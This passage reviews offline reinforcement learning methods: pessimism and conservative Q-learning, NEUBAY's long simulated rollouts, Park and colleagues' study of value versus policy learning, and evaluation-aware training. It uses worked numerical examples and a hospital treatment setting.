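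Pessimism does not aim for accurate predictions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates the underestimate in conservative Q-learning to the squared difference between the policies:

$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a|s)-b(a|s))^2}{b(a|s)}.$$

For the policy that gives fluids to 80% of patients on the toy ward, this sum is about 31. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the predicted value falls from 0.58 to 0.27, even with unlimited data. For a policy that gives fluids to 10%, the sum is 0.33 and the prediction falls by only 0.003. The reduction depends on how unusual the policy is, and would be the same if fluids were the better treatment.

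Minimising expected error and predicting pessimistically give different predictions and sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose one action is certainly worth 0.6, and the posterior for another has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Predicting 0.7 for the second action minimises the expected squared error, at 0.09. A pessimistic predictor that subtracts one standard deviation predicts 0.4, which doubles the expected squared error to 0.18 and leads the policy to choose the certain action. That choice gives up 0.1 on average but avoids the cases in which the second action is bad. If the prior behind the 0.7 is unreliable, avoiding those cases may be worth more than the 0.1.

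Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined whether pessimism is the best rule for tasks with one decision by comparing it with choosing the highest unadjusted estimate and with optimism, which raises uncertain estimates. In the worst case, all three rules have the lowest possible regret up to a logarithmic factor. This case occurs when the best action may be one with few records, which no rule can handle well.

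In a particular task, pessimism does well if the data contain many records of at least one good action, while optimism does better if the data cover the bad actions thoroughly and neglect the good ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that the first situation is more common when there are many actions. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records, their upper limit on regret is lower for pessimism than for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. Real data are not random in this way, but records from competent doctors or drivers should contain many good actions. Pessimism is also optimal under a standard that compares regret with how hard it is to estimate the best action's value.

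The conclusion changes if the system can learn after deployment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions and 100 steps. In the data, the first action succeeds half the time and the second never appears. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always takes the first action. A policy trained for the highest average return over plausible tasks tries the second action briefly, then keeps whichever works better. This policy loses slightly if the second action is worse but gains much more if it is better.

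Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots by training on simulated experience from a set of learned models. It has no uncertainty penalty, so it limits overestimation by simulating long sequences, often 64 to 512 steps, before adding the bootstrapped value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error in that value shrinks to 53% of its size after 64 steps and to 0.6% after 512. The simulated rewards also contain errors, so NEUBAY stops a sequence when the models disagree too much.

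Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that had moderate coverage. Avoiding pessimism is therefore practical, at least in simulated control. But the main advantage of avoiding it depends on trying uncertain actions, which a hospital may be unable to justify.

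### Is the value predictor the main obstacle?

Park and colleagues questioned whether these systems most need better value predictions. A policy can also fail because training makes poor use of the predictor, or because the policy itself generalises badly to the states it reaches.

One study separated value learning from policy learning and varied the amount of data for each, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. The method for turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. The main exception was a large maze with sparse rewards, where value learning mattered more. In a walking task with varied exploratory data, weighted copying scored 99 and constrained maximisation scored 191, both using values from implicit Q-learning. Constrained maximisation did about as well as weighted copying or better in 15 of 16 comparisons.

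Park and colleagues measured the squared difference between each policy's actions and an expert's on training states, on held-out states from the same data, and on the states that the policy itself visited. They then continued training the policies in the simulator. In many of the six tasks, the error on visited states fell while the other two errors stayed flat. The error on visited states was also the best indicator of performance. So a policy, like a value predictor, can have a gap between held-out error and target error.

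In the tests, data with wider coverage often produced better policies than data with better actions but narrower coverage. Adjusting each action while the policy was running, in the direction that raised its predicted value, also helped in many tasks. This suggests that the predictor contained useful information about new states that the policy had not learned.

Value errors can still matter despite these findings, because all the methods in the study already kept either value learning or the policy close to recorded actions, which suppresses the worst overestimation. The continued training also updated the value predictor, so the improvement on visited states may have come partly from better value predictions. Still, the study shows that reducing a predictor's target error may bring little benefit if the policy cannot use the improved predictions.

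### Training policies that are easier to evaluate

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, propose choosing a policy partly for how accurately an evaluator can predict its value. Their method maximises

$$J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[(V^\pi(s)-\hat V(s))^2\big],$$

where $s$ is a starting state, $J$ is here the unscaled expected return, and $\beta$ sets the importance of accurate evaluation. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 and a squared error of 4, while another has a return of 9 and a squared error of 1. The method prefers the second when $\beta$ is above 1/3. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if the evaluator stays fixed, raising $\beta$ can never increase the return of the best policy under this objective. In their experiments with a fixed evaluator, larger values of $\beta$ did reduce both the error and the return.

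The evaluator is therefore trained along with the policy. Before each update, the policy runs for a few steps from five test states. The evaluator receives those states and the resulting returns, and uses them to predict the policy's value when it starts from other states. The table compares this system's results with those of standard training followed by off-policy evaluation, averaged over 20 runs.

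| | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value error, standard training with FQE | 29.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
| Value error, standard training with the best of three estimators | 5.3 | 35.3 | 15.8 |
| Value error, evaluation-aware training | 4.2 | 13.9 | 16.5 |
| Return relative to standard training | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The error fell clearly in Reacher and modestly in HalfCheetah, with no loss of return. The difference in Ant was well within the variation between runs. In a small navigation task, the evaluator remained more accurate than the alternatives when the test environment lacked the real environment's obstacles.

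Part of the gain may come from more predictable outcomes. In practice, the policy update compares the prediction with the return of a single episode, so the penalty includes both the evaluator's error and the variance of the returns. The penalty therefore favours policies with consistent returns, which may be desirable but is a different aim from accurate evaluation.

The method also requires running each new policy in the deployment environment or a faithful simulator, and the main tests used 10 million interactions. A hospital with only past records cannot do this. For such cases, Bastani and colleagues point to methods that choose the policy most likely to show a statistically significant improvement under inverse-propensity weighting. These methods may reject a policy with a larger expected gain because the gain cannot be confirmed from the available records.
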